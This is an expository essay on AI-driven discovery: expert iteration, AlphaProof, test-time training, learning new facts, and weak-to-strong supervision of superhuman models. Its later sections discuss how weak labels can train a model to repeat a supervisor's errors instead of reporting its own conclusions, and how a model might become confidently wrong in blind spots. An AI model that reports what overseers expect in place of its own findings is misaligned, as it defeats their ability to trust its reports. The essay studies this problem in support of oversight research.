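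Noise makes the best result of a large search look better than it is. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 equally good mixtures, with a typical measurement error of 10%. The winner will appear to be about 32% better than average, but a second measurement of it will usually be much closer to average. A closed-loop system that doesn't repeat its best measurements will therefore base its next experiments partly on measurement error. At that level of noise, a laboratory needs about 63 measurements of each of two mixtures to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 5% difference between them.

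Instruments limit which questions a loop can test. Adam measured growth, the A-Lab read X-ray patterns, and Ginkgo's robots moved liquids. General-purpose robots are still at a basic stage. In *LabEvolver*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) connected a language model to a robot arm, a camera, a balance and a water-quality meter. The system learned to pour set amounts and to adjust the acidity and conductivity of solutions. After each run it wrote down what had worked, such as how much acid to add first at a given starting acidity, and these notes cut the time for adjusting acidity by 48%. The notes are stored in a memory file, so the model's weights stay the same.

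*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of the evidence up to August 2026, concludes that self-driving laboratories have been shown to work within set bounds, but not to be reliable without supervision. Sensors misread, parts wear out, and a spoiled sample can't be reset the way a failed program can. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London quoted by Scripps News, thinks robots are not close to handling the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

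Some experiments would be slow even with better robots. A drug that damages the liver of one patient in 10,000 may look harmless in every cell culture. A trial needs about 30,000 patients for there to be a 95% chance of at least one case, and they have to take the drug for as long as the damage takes to appear.

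## Training discoveries back into the model's weights

AlphaEvolve stores its discoveries in code files and LabEvolver stores its discoveries in notes, but the weights of their underlying language models stay the same. If somebody deletes those files or notes, the system has to search again.

In the sense of "knows" used here, a system that includes the file knows the result, but the model alone does not. One can test this by asking the model once without the notes or the search.

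A discovery stored in a file is exact and easy to correct, but it covers only the problem somebody searched. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) notes that search algorithms plan strong actions from a single position without learning anything that generalises to other positions, whereas neural networks can generalise. A model that has learned from a search may therefore do better on problems that nobody has searched.

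### Expert iteration in AlphaZero

*Expert iteration* uses search to improve on a model's own choices, then trains the model to make the improved choices directly. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) named the method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, where they call the slow search the "expert" and the fast network the "apprentice".

AlphaZero works this way. Suppose its network gives three legal moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The search then takes 800 steps, the number AlphaZero used in training. Each step picks the move with the highest value of

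Q + P · √T / (1 + N),

follows it some way into the game and records how good the resulting position looks. Q is the average result for that move so far, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of earlier steps that tried it, and T is the total number of steps. (AlphaZero also multiplies the second term by a constant, which I take as 1.) At first the third move gets little attention, because its P is low. But its results turn out better than the others', so its Q rises and the search returns to it more and more often.

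By the end, the search has visited the three moves 80, 120 and 600 times, so the second term is about 0.17 for the first move, 0.09 for the second and 0.005 for the third. The search always picks the move with the highest total, which keeps the totals close together. The third move's average result must therefore be about 0.17 better than the first move's, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

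The training target is each move's share of the visits:

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 80 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.4 | 120 | 0.15 |
| Third | 0.1 | 600 | 0.75 |

Training lowers the penalty −Σ π log p, where π is the target and p is the network's probability. The penalty starts at 1.93 and reaches its minimum of 0.73 when the network matches the target exactly. The network would then choose the third move 75% of the time without any search.

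### How the gains compound, and when they stop

In this example, the search multiplied the odds of the best move by 27, from 1:9 to 3:1. If each round of search and training had the same effect, a move that started with a probability of 0.1% would reach 2.6% after one round, 42% after two and 95% after three. The reweighting formula for reinforcement learning also multiplies odds, but expert iteration starts each round from the improved network.

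Improvement in one position also helps in others. Once the network plays later positions better, the search evaluates earlier positions more accurately and finds improvements it previously missed.

Anthony and colleagues measured one round of this cycle in the board game Hex. They trained a network on about 400,000 positions to imitate a search that used 10,000 simulated games per move. The network, playing without any search, won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. They then used the network to guide a new search, which beat the old one in 97% of games. Doubling the old search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%.

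Training does not always transfer all the strength of search into the network's weights. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) gives AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. At those ratings, the network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games. The network alone is rated slightly below the program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. It therefore played very strongly without search, but much of the strength that put AlphaGo Zero beyond every human still came from searching during the game.

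According to Anthony and colleagues, the speed of improvement depends on how much better the search is than the network and on how closely the new network approaches the search. Progress stops if the search is no better than the network or if the new network gets no closer to the search. A search that is too short can make the network worse. Suppose the search in the example had only 16 steps and spent nine on the first move, seven on the second and none on the third, which is the best. The target for the third move would then be zero. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) notes that AlphaZero does not guarantee improvement when the search is small, and describes a variant called Gumbel AlphaZero that does.

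The search also depends on the network's estimates of who is winning. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains that search improves the policy only if these estimates are accurate enough. KataGo badly misjudged ring positions, and even ten million steps of search often failed to correct its estimates. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a program that trains only against its current self can overfit to that opponent.

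### Language models that learn from their own checked solutions

For a language model, the simplest search is to write several solutions and keep those that a verifier accepts. STaR, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2022, turned this into a training cycle. The model writes out its reasoning for each question, the researchers fine-tune it on the attempts that reach the right answer, and the cycle repeats.

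A question the model never gets right adds nothing to the training data, so Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer, asked it for reasoning that led there, and then trained it on that reasoning as if it had not seen the answer. On a test of common-sense questions, a model with 6 billion weights scored 72.5%, compared with 60.0% when they trained it to give answers without reasoning. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, it scored 10.7% compared with 5.8%. The common-sense questions have five options, so the model probably learned from some bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

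Later work found that repeating this process helps language models less than it helps game-playing systems. In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Singh and colleagues at Google found that fine-tuning a model on its own checked solutions worked better than fine-tuning it on human-written ones. But further rounds brought smaller gains and, in programming, could make the model worse, probably because it overfitted to a small set of problems. AlphaZero doesn't have this problem because each new game produces new positions.

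Formal proof offers a better supply of problems. Polu and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2022 that alternating proof search with training solved many more problems than search alone with the same computing budget. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, applied the idea on a much larger scale. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how they built it:

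1. They pretrained a network with 3 billion weights on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics.
2. They fine-tuned it on about 300,000 proof steps that people had written in Lean.
3. A language model translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into about 80 million formal statements.
4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, with a tree search that its network guided and Lean checked, and the network trained on the results.

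A bad translation did little harm because it still gave AlphaProof a definite statement to try to prove or disprove. The last stage used about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's specialised processors).

The network did better on problems outside the training set, so it had learned much of what the searches found rather than just memorizing known proofs. The final version solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 search steps, a level that earlier versions could not reach even with vastly more search.

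For hard problems AlphaProof can also train while it works. It generates many variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and practises on those before returning to the original. Hubert and colleagues compared this with search alone on Olympiad problems and on problems from the Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates:

| Average computation per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
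|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row uses 1,000 times as much computation as the second. If search had kept improving at the rate it showed between two minutes and 12 hours, 1,000 times more of it would have added about 12 points on the Olympiad problems and 14 on the Putnam problems. Training on variants added 15 and 17. Its advantage is probably larger than these gaps of about three points, because search usually has diminishing returns, but the figures do not compare the two methods using equal amounts of computation.

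AlphaProof solved three problems at the 2024 Olympiad after two to three days of such training on each. It did much better on past Olympiad problems in number theory (75.7%) than in combinatorics (20.3%). Competition problems draw on a fixed set of mathematical ideas, and Hubert and colleagues say that research mathematics would also require a system to build new theory.

### Training during the search for one answer

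*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, January 2026) describes TTT-Discover, a system that trains a language model on its own attempts at a single open problem. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The model makes 512 attempts at each of 50 steps, starting from the better earlier solutions, and a program scores each attempt. A full run of 25,600 attempts costs about $500.

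Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore raises

log E[exp(βR)],

where R is an attempt's reward and a larger β gives more influence to the best attempts. Suppose one policy always earns 1, while another earns 0.5 on 99% of attempts and 2 on the rest. The first has the higher average, 1 against 0.515. With β = 10, however, the first scores 10 on this objective and the second about 15.4.

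Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the parts separately on the task of writing a fast program for graphics processors. The best human entry ran in 1,371 microseconds.

| Version | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts, no training | 5,352 |
| Training, but every attempt starts from scratch | 5,274 |
| Attempts build on earlier solutions, no training | 2,061 |
| Both | 1,203 |

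Most of the gain came from building on earlier solutions, as in evolutionary search. Training alone barely helped, but the system needed both to beat the human programmers. Each figure appears to be the best result of one run, so small differences in the table mean little.

TTT-Discover lowered the best known upper bound on an old problem of Erdős, about how much two sets of numbers must overlap, from AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 to 0.380876. The unchanged model reached 0.380906 with 25,600 independent attempts, so more than a third of the improvement over AlphaEvolve needed no training. On another problem, TTT-Discover did not match AlphaEvolve's bound. The method so far works only with graded scores. Training on a score can also narrow what the model tries, and *CURIO* (2026) adds a curiosity signal to counter this. Its code was more varied than TTT-Discover's on two problems, although programs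 that look different can use the same strategy.

TTT-Discover aims to find one solution to one problem, not to produce a better general model. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolution Fine-Tuning* that such systems discard the changed weights once they have solved the task. The discovery is therefore saved in a file rather than in the model.

### Does practice at searching transfer?

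Lee and colleagues tried to train the experience gained during search into models' weights. They had a large Qwen model run evolutionary searches on 371 tasks and recorded about 156,000 steps. They then trained four smaller models on steps that had raised the score, leaving some tasks out for testing. The smaller models learned to improve a solution, given the earlier attempts and their scores.

Lee and colleagues report an average gain of 10.22% on held-out tasks. That is close to the figure for their largest model alone:

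| Student model | Average gain on ten tasks |
|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | 1.6% |
| 4 billion weights | 3.4% |
| 8 billion weights | 3.2% |
| 9 billion weights | 10.2% |

The 9-billion-weight model's average gain depends heavily on one task, packing circles into a square, where it improved by 65%. Its median gain was about 2%. On six competitive programming problems, its average score rose from 32 to 46, but the 8-billion-weight model's score hardly changed. The training set also included other mathematical optimisation problems and variants of Erdős problems, so some test tasks may closely resemble training problems.

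There is some evidence that the training transfers to new tasks. Increasing the number of training tasks from 15 to 355 improved results on held-out tasks by 14.1% on average. Results also depended heavily on which steps were in the training data. On the Erdős overlap problem, where lower scores are better, the 8-billion-weight model improved from 0.404 to 0.381 after training on successful steps, but worsened to 0.492 when the data included steps that made a solution worse or left its score unchanged.

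The benefit of earlier practice nearly disappeared once the model could also train during the search. On the same problem, the practised 8-billion-weight model then reached 0.380948, very slightly better than the unpractised model's 0.380956. The two models tied on two circle-packing problems.

### Teaching a model a new fact

A model can learn a skill such as finding the next proof step from many examples, but a laboratory result may be a single sentence, such as "compound X damages the liver." Fine-tuning can teach a model to repeat that sentence without teaching it to use the fact. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts of the form "A is B" and found that they could not answer questions that gave B and asked for A. A model fine-tuned on the liver result might therefore fail to name compound X when asked which compounds damage the liver.

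*Physics of Language Models*, a series of controlled experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, found a related problem using invented biographies. When each biography appeared in only one wording, a model could memorise the text but rarely answer questions about people who weren't in its question-and-answer training. With several wordings of each biography, it answered nearly all such questions. The number of ways a fact is worded in training seems to affect whether a model can use it.

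Fine-tuned models can sometimes infer facts that their training data doesn't state. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on distances between an unnamed city and known cities, and it could then identify the unnamed city as Paris. They call this connecting the dots and found it unreliable, especially in smaller models. Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that models generally drew more flexible conclusions from facts in the prompt than from the same facts learned by fine-tuning. Adding the conclusions drawn from the prompt to the fine-tuning data narrowed the difference.

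*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, automates this by having a model write out the implications of a passage and then train on them. The model's accuracy on questions about the passage, answered without seeing the text, rose from about 33% to 47%. Training on the passage alone hardly helped. But as the model learned more passages in sequence, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

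This *catastrophic forgetting* is an old problem, and learning new facts can also make a model less accurate about facts it already knew. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar facts. It learned the unfamiliar ones slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about things it had known before.

Continual learning, in which a model learns new things without losing old ones, has made some progress. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld and colleagues, January 2026) uses the model as its own teacher. One copy has an expert's example in its prompt and the other does not. The second copy writes text, and training moves its probabilities on that text towards the first copy's. Because the text is the model's own, the weights need to change less than if the model copied the example word for word. The paper reports better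 results on new tasks and much less forgetting than with ordinary fine-tuning, including when one model learned several skills in turn. But a research system might want to add thousands of results each month, far more than the few skills learned in sequence here, so a database remains the safer place for single facts.

### When discoveries become pretraining data

Discoveries can also reach a later model's weights through pretraining, for example when people learn from an AI system and their work enters the training data. Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players over seven decades and found that the players' decisions became better and more novel after superhuman Go programs appeared. A language model trained on recent game records and commentary therefore learns some ideas that came from self-play, even though people wrote the text. AlphaGo's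 move 37 would have been new to any model with a 2015 cutoff, but it is now a standard example in writing about AI.

Model output also enters the data directly. The "Okay" that unlocked Olmo's reasoning came from text that another model had written, and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts are now public. A later model may still not learn them. If the manuscripts average 20,000 tokens, they total about 14 million, or roughly one token in a million in a corpus the size of Llama 3's. Results that people discuss, simplify and reuse will appear in many wordings, which should make them much easier to learn. A developer can speed up the learning by giving chosen results more weight in the training data or by generating restatements of them.

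Errors can spread the same way. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts and revised others, but copies of the first versions may remain online, and pretraining rewards a model for predicting a wrong proof just as much as a right one. A developer could keep only proofs that Lean accepts, but that would leave out more than half of the main results.

As discoveries enter the training data, different models can acquire the same knowledge in different ways. Suppose a base model from 2027 proves one of the October theorems on its first attempt. Comparing it with its own reinforcement-trained version would suggest that the proof came from pretraining, which would be correct for that model. But OpenAI's unreleased model would still have proved the theorem first, through some mixture of pretraining, reinforcement learning and search.

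## What weak supervision can draw out in each case

Two models with the same knowledge can respond differently to the same supervisor because one learned it from human text and the other from a score. Weak-to-strong experiments provide most of the evidence on what a supervisor with imperfect labels, like the regulator in the earlier example, can draw out of a model.

### Language, chess and preferences

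The students in the 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues were base models, so whatever the weak labels drew out had come from pretraining. The students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but the share of the gap they recovered (PGR) depended heavily on the task:

| Task | PGR after plain fine-tuning on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language classification | Above 0.2 even across the widest gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for trusting its own answers, which raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 at the widest gap |
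| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size | Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the answers, without the preferences, which added 0.1 to 0.2 |

The method that helped in language classification uses a penalty with two parts:

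(1 − α) · (penalty against the weak label) + α · (penalty against the student's own firm answer).

For the largest students, α rose to 0.75 during training. If the supervisor labels a statement false and the student leans towards true, the two parts then act like a single label of "75% true", so the student still leans towards true. The method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning when the student was small. It relies on knowing how many examples belong in each of two classes, so it doesn't extend easily to open-ended answers.

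A student with unlimited weak labels would learn to reproduce all of them, including the mistakes, and its PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues saw early signs of this when the gap between supervisor and student was large, as the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the labels.

The experimenters think their results may be too optimistic about superhuman models. Many of their test questions, such as simple science questions, probably appeared in the pretraining data in some form, whereas superhuman knowledge may be entirely latent. Future models will also be good at predicting what people say, and so at copying a human supervisor's mistakes. To test an extreme case of this copying, the experimenters included in every question a sentence stating the supervisor's answer. PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to about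 0.05 with the two-part penalty.

### A student that had never seen a label

Burns and colleagues also ran a small test with images, where the student's knowledge was latent. The students were DINO networks, which learn from pictures without labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that gets 56.6% of the test images right. AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. They used these labels to train a simple linear classifier on top of each DINO network, left the network's own weights unchanged, and tested the classifier on 10,000 other photographs.

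| Student | Accuracy with AlexNet's labels | Accuracy with correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller DINO network | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| Larger DINO network | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both students beat AlexNet, so weak labels can draw out knowledge that a model acquired without labels. The larger network gained more accuracy but recovered a smaller share of what it could do, which would be a bad sign if the pattern held for much larger gaps between supervisor and student.

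The test is easier for the student than a superhuman case would be, because human categories shaped DINO's training data. DINO's developers trained it without labels, but on ImageNet's own photographs, which people had collected category by category. DINO also learned by self-supervision, so the experiment provides little evidence about knowledge from reinforcement learning.

### Why weak labels succeed

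If weak labels work by drawing on pretraining, they should fail on a model that has had very little of it. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this on 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, which the developers of these open models had saved throughout pretraining. They trained each copy to judge which answers were more helpful or more harmless, using labels from a model with about a billion weights.

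The earliest copies did not beat their supervisors. Later ones did, and their accuracy eventually levelled off. Yao and colleagues call this a phase transition, although they also describe the improvement as progressive. Their example of the early stage is the first 15 Pythia copies, which cover only about the first 3% of training because Pythia's developers saved copies much more often at the start. Helpfulness and harmlessness are common ideas in human writing, and a model may need far more pretraining before weak labels can draw out rarer ones.

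The effect also correlated with how well a linear classifier could read the concept from a copy's internal activity. For Pythia on harmlessness, this measure explained about 90% of the variation in the students' results (R² ≈ 0.90). But the students appear to have been linear classifiers on top of frozen networks, so the experiment's design partly produces this correlation.

#### What the proofs assume

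Yao and colleagues also prove a version of the result in a simplified model, where a concept is a single direction in a space of d dimensions. Pretraining uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which the data vary most. A random direction in 10,000 dimensions typically lies about 89.4° from the correct one. A student that starts from a random direction and sees a number of examples proportional to d learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. A student that starts close enough moves towards the correct direction until the supervisor's systematic errors stop it. The proof guarantees this only for starting points within 0.6° to 6.1° of the correct direction, depending on the network, but simulations succeeded from up to about 50° away. The proof assumes that the main pattern in the pretraining data is relevant to the task and that the supervisor's bias is limited.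 Yao and colleagues acknowledge that other theories produce weak-to-strong generalization without pretraining, for example through strong regularisation.

Awano and Suzuki assume that pretraining has found a small subspace containing the right direction, but not the direction itself. They also assume that the student's neurons are already grouped by task, that the student queries the supervisor almost entirely on inputs from that subspace, and that the supervisor is already nearly aligned with the right direction. Suppose the full space has 10,000 dimensions, the subspace has 100, and the task's signal is moderately hard to detect (an "information exponent" of 4). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the student needs about 1,000 examples, while their procedure for training the supervisor needs about ten billion. However, the theorem guarantees only that the student aligns with the right direction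 to within about the supervisor's own error. It proves that weak labels can locate a feature with few examples, but not that the student will know the feature better than its supervisor does.

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, assume that the strong model's answers are a mixture of several concepts and that the desired behaviour lies within that mixture. They prove that plain fine-tuning on biased weak labels has a limit. Let W be the squared bias of the supervisor and S that of the strong model before training. Their bound implies that even the best compromise between the two leaves an error of at least

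W · S / (W + S),

which is half of the original error when W and S are equal. More labels do not help, because the labels are all biased in the same way.

Their alternative is to put some weakly labelled examples in the strong model's prompt, have it write new answers, and train it on those. In one example, the goal is to answer questions like a pirate. The weak model, Falcon-7B, gets the style right but says that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. GPT-3.5 picks up the style from the examples and correctly names Paul Newman. It could correct the mistake only because it already knew who was in the film.

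#### Errors that the student can copy

The kind of error seems to matter as much as the number. Burns and colleagues gave students equally accurate labels with different kinds of mistakes. When the mistakes were random, the students became much more accurate than the labels, because nothing in the questions predicted the mistakes, but they gained almost nothing when they could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly.

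In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) find in theory that a student gains more the more it disagrees with its supervisor. But a student that disagrees can still be wrong. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) warn that a strong model can become confidently wrong on examples in its supervisor's blind spots, where the supervisor would be unlikely to notice.

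### The pessimistic argument

If weak labels work by drawing on what a model already represents, there seems to be a simple argument that they will fail for superhuman knowledge:

1. Superhuman competence will come from reinforcement learning, search or experiment.
2. Competence of this kind is not in any pretrained representation.
3. Weak labels elicit only what a model represents.
4. Therefore weak labels will elicit no superhuman competence.

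The first premise has good support in games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that learned an online strategy game by self-play, without human demonstrations. It held the top of the public one-against-one ranking over two months and beat the strongest human players. But the premise is too broad, because pretraining can also produce some superhuman knowledge, such as connections between papers that nobody has read together.

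The second premise holds for such a program, which had no pretraining. It is doubtful for language models, because many of their gains from reinforcement learning came from abilities the base model already had.

The third premise is mostly right about elicitation, but a model can also learn from labels. The regulator could train a model with no knowledge of toxicology to repeat her judgements. The argument therefore shows at most that weak labels cannot take such a model beyond the supervisor's level.

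The argument also has a gap, because its second premise is about what pretraining put into a model and its third is about what the model represents now, after all its training. To reach the conclusion, the pessimist needs a stronger second premise, that weak labels can't reach any representation of the new competence.

#### New representations

That stronger premise may be false, because training on outcomes changes a network's internal features as well as its answers. AlphaZero's network, for example, came to represent human chess concepts. Awano and Suzuki's proof does not depend on where the student's subspace came from, so a network that found it by self-play would also satisfy that assumption.

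A model that has never read human writing may even have an advantage. It has had no practice at predicting what people say, so it may find the regulator's mistakes harder to copy. A model trained on the whole internet would probably be much better at guessing which compounds she will misjudge. For the model without that training, her errors would look more like random noise, which is the easiest kind of error to ignore.

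The pessimist can reply that a network trained on a score will represent what helps it score well, which may not be what the regulator asks about. Her labels might draw out what the laboratory-trained model already knows about whether a compound will kill liver cells in the assay, but still have to teach it whether the compound is safe to sell. The pessimistic argument is therefore strongest for questions furthest from the reward.

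#### Skills that need no labels

If a skill has a good verifier, as chess does, developers can train it without weak labels, so it matters much less whether weak labels could have elicited it.

Many fields have no good verifier, however, so developers may fall back on a poor one. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied the effects in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning with very few problems, wrong answer keys, or rewards computed from the model's own output.

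The results depended on pretraining. A 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining, trained on eight mathematics problems, kept improving for about 300 steps and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. A 3-billion-weight Llama model trained on the same problems largely memorised them, reaching its maximum reward after 55 steps and gaining 10.8 points. When at least half of the answer keys were wrong, Llama did worse on mathematics and Qwen did worse on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. More mathematical pretraining, followed by fine-tuning on worked reasoning, let a Llama base model learn under all three kinds of weak reward.

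Weak verifiers, like weak labels, therefore seem to work best where pretraining has prepared the model. This supports the pessimist in fields with neither a reliable check nor much human writing.

#### An honest report instead of the skill

The regulator needs the model to report its conclusions, and she can get that without becoming a toxicologist or teaching it toxicology. Burns and colleagues list similar targets for a superhuman model: whether a statement is true, whether an action is dangerous, whether some code has a security hole. Even if a model learned its toxicology from a laboratory, it could have learned from pretraining what it means to answer a question truthfully. Her labels would then only have to get it to apply that understanding to toxicology.

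This may be the most serious objection to the pessimistic argument, because it is compatible with all three premises. Even if weak labels cannot elicit the skill, it may not be necessary for them to do so.

But it is hard to train a model to be honest using labels. Suppose she labels 1,000 compounds and gets 100 wrong. A model that reports its own correct conclusions agrees with 900 of her labels, while a model that predicts *what she would say* can agree with all 1,000. Training on her labels favours the second model. If she uses only compounds she is sure about, both models agree with every label, so the data no longer distinguish them.

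She would also be relying on the model's honesty to carry over from easy cases to hard ones. Burns and colleagues ran a similar test of skill, training models with correct labels on easy examples only. On language tasks, large models often did well on the harder examples. In chess, models fine-tuned on easy puzzles did no better on the hardest puzzles than they had before fine-tuning.

Their plan for superhuman models also assumes that the base model is highly capable but has no long-term goals, and so has no reason to deceive anyone. If an ability appears only after long reinforcement learning on outcomes, no base model has it, and the regulator would have to question a system that had already spent a long time learning to get results.

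#### Results outside the weights

Discoveries stored outside a network, such as AlphaEvolve's programs or GPT-5's recipe for making a protein, don't need to be elicited, because anyone can run the program or repeat the measurement.

People can follow the recipe without knowing why it works or when it will stop working. They also have to understand what they inspect. A computer can check a Lean proof of more than a million lines, but a person has to judge whether a program of that length does anything harmful, and that judgement is another weak label. Files are still easier to supervise than weights, because several people can examine the same file, test parts of it and return to it later. This advantage shrinks when developers train discoveries back into the model, as they do in expert iteration.

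### Students that have had reinforcement learning

A few experiments come close to testing the argument directly, using students or supervisors already trained with reinforcement learning. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, used a 1.5-billion-weight supervisor that reinforcement learning had improved from 28.5% to 51.3% on AIME 2024. One of their students, R1-Distill-7B, started at 56.7%. DeepSeek had built that student by fine-tuning a Qwen model on text from R1, DeepSeek's reinforcement-trained model.

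When the student learned to imitate the supervisor, its score fell to about 50%. Feng and colleagues then taught it only how the supervisor had *changed* during reinforcement learning. In the ideal version of their method, the new student gives an answer a probability proportional to

(old student) × (supervisor after ÷ supervisor before)^(1/c),

where each term is the probability that model gives the answer and a larger c keeps the student closer to its starting point. Suppose the student is undecided between two steps, at 50% each. Reinforcement learning raised the supervisor's probability for the better step from 10% to 30%, and lowered the other from 90% to 70%. Imitation would pull the student down towards 30%. With c = 1, the formula gives the better step a weight of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the other 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.39, so the student chooses the better step 79% of the time.

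With this method, the student rose to 63.1%. Qwen3-4B, which started even further above the supervisor, went from 72.5% to 77.6%. The gain for R1-Distill-7B is about two of the 30 AIME problems, so the evidence is modest, though the other students improved too. The experiment shows that copying a weaker supervisor can damage a strong model, but that the supervisor may still have something useful to teach it. However, this supervisor was trained with a verifier, which a human regulator may not have.

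*SwS* (2025) is closer to ordinary weak labelling. The student was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been through a first round of training. A teacher that was generally weaker, but possibly better in some areas, wrote answers to new practice problems. A filter then removed problems on which student and teacher consistently disagreed, and the student improved further by practising on the rest. Because these were mostly problems whose answers the student could already reach, the improvement looks like sharpening. The filter would also have removed any problem that the teacher got right and the student always got wrong.

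In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), stronger models learned from worked solutions written by much smaller reasoning models. The students surpassed their teachers and did better than when they were trained by reinforcement learning. Their own ability had not come from reinforcement learning, so the result shows what a pretrained model can learn from a weak reasoner.

All of these experiments test mathematical reasoning, a subject humans have written about extensively. The pessimistic argument is about skills that only reinforcement learning could have given the student, and the student had no such skill in any of these experiments.

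### An experiment that could decide it

Games again offer the cleanest test. Experimenters could train two chess networks of the same size until they play equally well. One would learn by predicting moves in recorded games, and the other only by self-play. A third network, starting from random weights, would show how much a network learns from the labels alone.

A small network would then label positions for all three, and the experimenters would also train each of them on correct labels to find its ceiling. The questions should differ in how closely they relate to winning:

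| Question about a position | If the pessimistic argument is right | If self-play builds representations that labels can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Which side wins with best play? | The self-play network does no better than the random one | It does about as well as the network trained on recorded games |
| Would a human coach call the king exposed? | The same | It does well, though perhaps less well than the other trained network |
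| Would a beginner find the position confusing? | The same | It may do poorly, since winning doesn't require the concept |

If the supervisor is right on 70% of positions and the ceiling is 90%, a PGR of 0.5 means 80% accuracy and a PGR of 0.25 means 75%. Distinguishing the two takes about 1,100 test positions per network. The experimenters would also need to repeat the training several times, since results can differ between runs of the same network.

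The same set-up could test honesty. The experimenters would give the supervisor a known blind spot, such as always calling a certain type of lost endgame a draw. The self-play network already chooses moves using its own estimate of who is winning. If it moves as though such an endgame is lost but answers "draw" when asked, training on the labels has led it to repeat the supervisor's judgment instead of reporting its own estimate.

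A version with language models could use the invented rule systems of Wang, Li and colleagues, which no pretraining data describe. The experimenters would take a base model and a copy that had practised the rules by reinforcement learning, and train both on the same weak labels to judge whether a proposed solution is right. They would also train the base model separately on correct labels. If the practised copy with weak labels beat the base model with correct labels, the weak labels must have drawn out something that reinforcement learning had added. If it did no better than the base model with weak labels, that would be evidence for the pessimist's view, at least for a small model and a short run.

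Either version should also include some labels from people, because a student trained on human writing may predict people's mistakes much more easily than a small network's.
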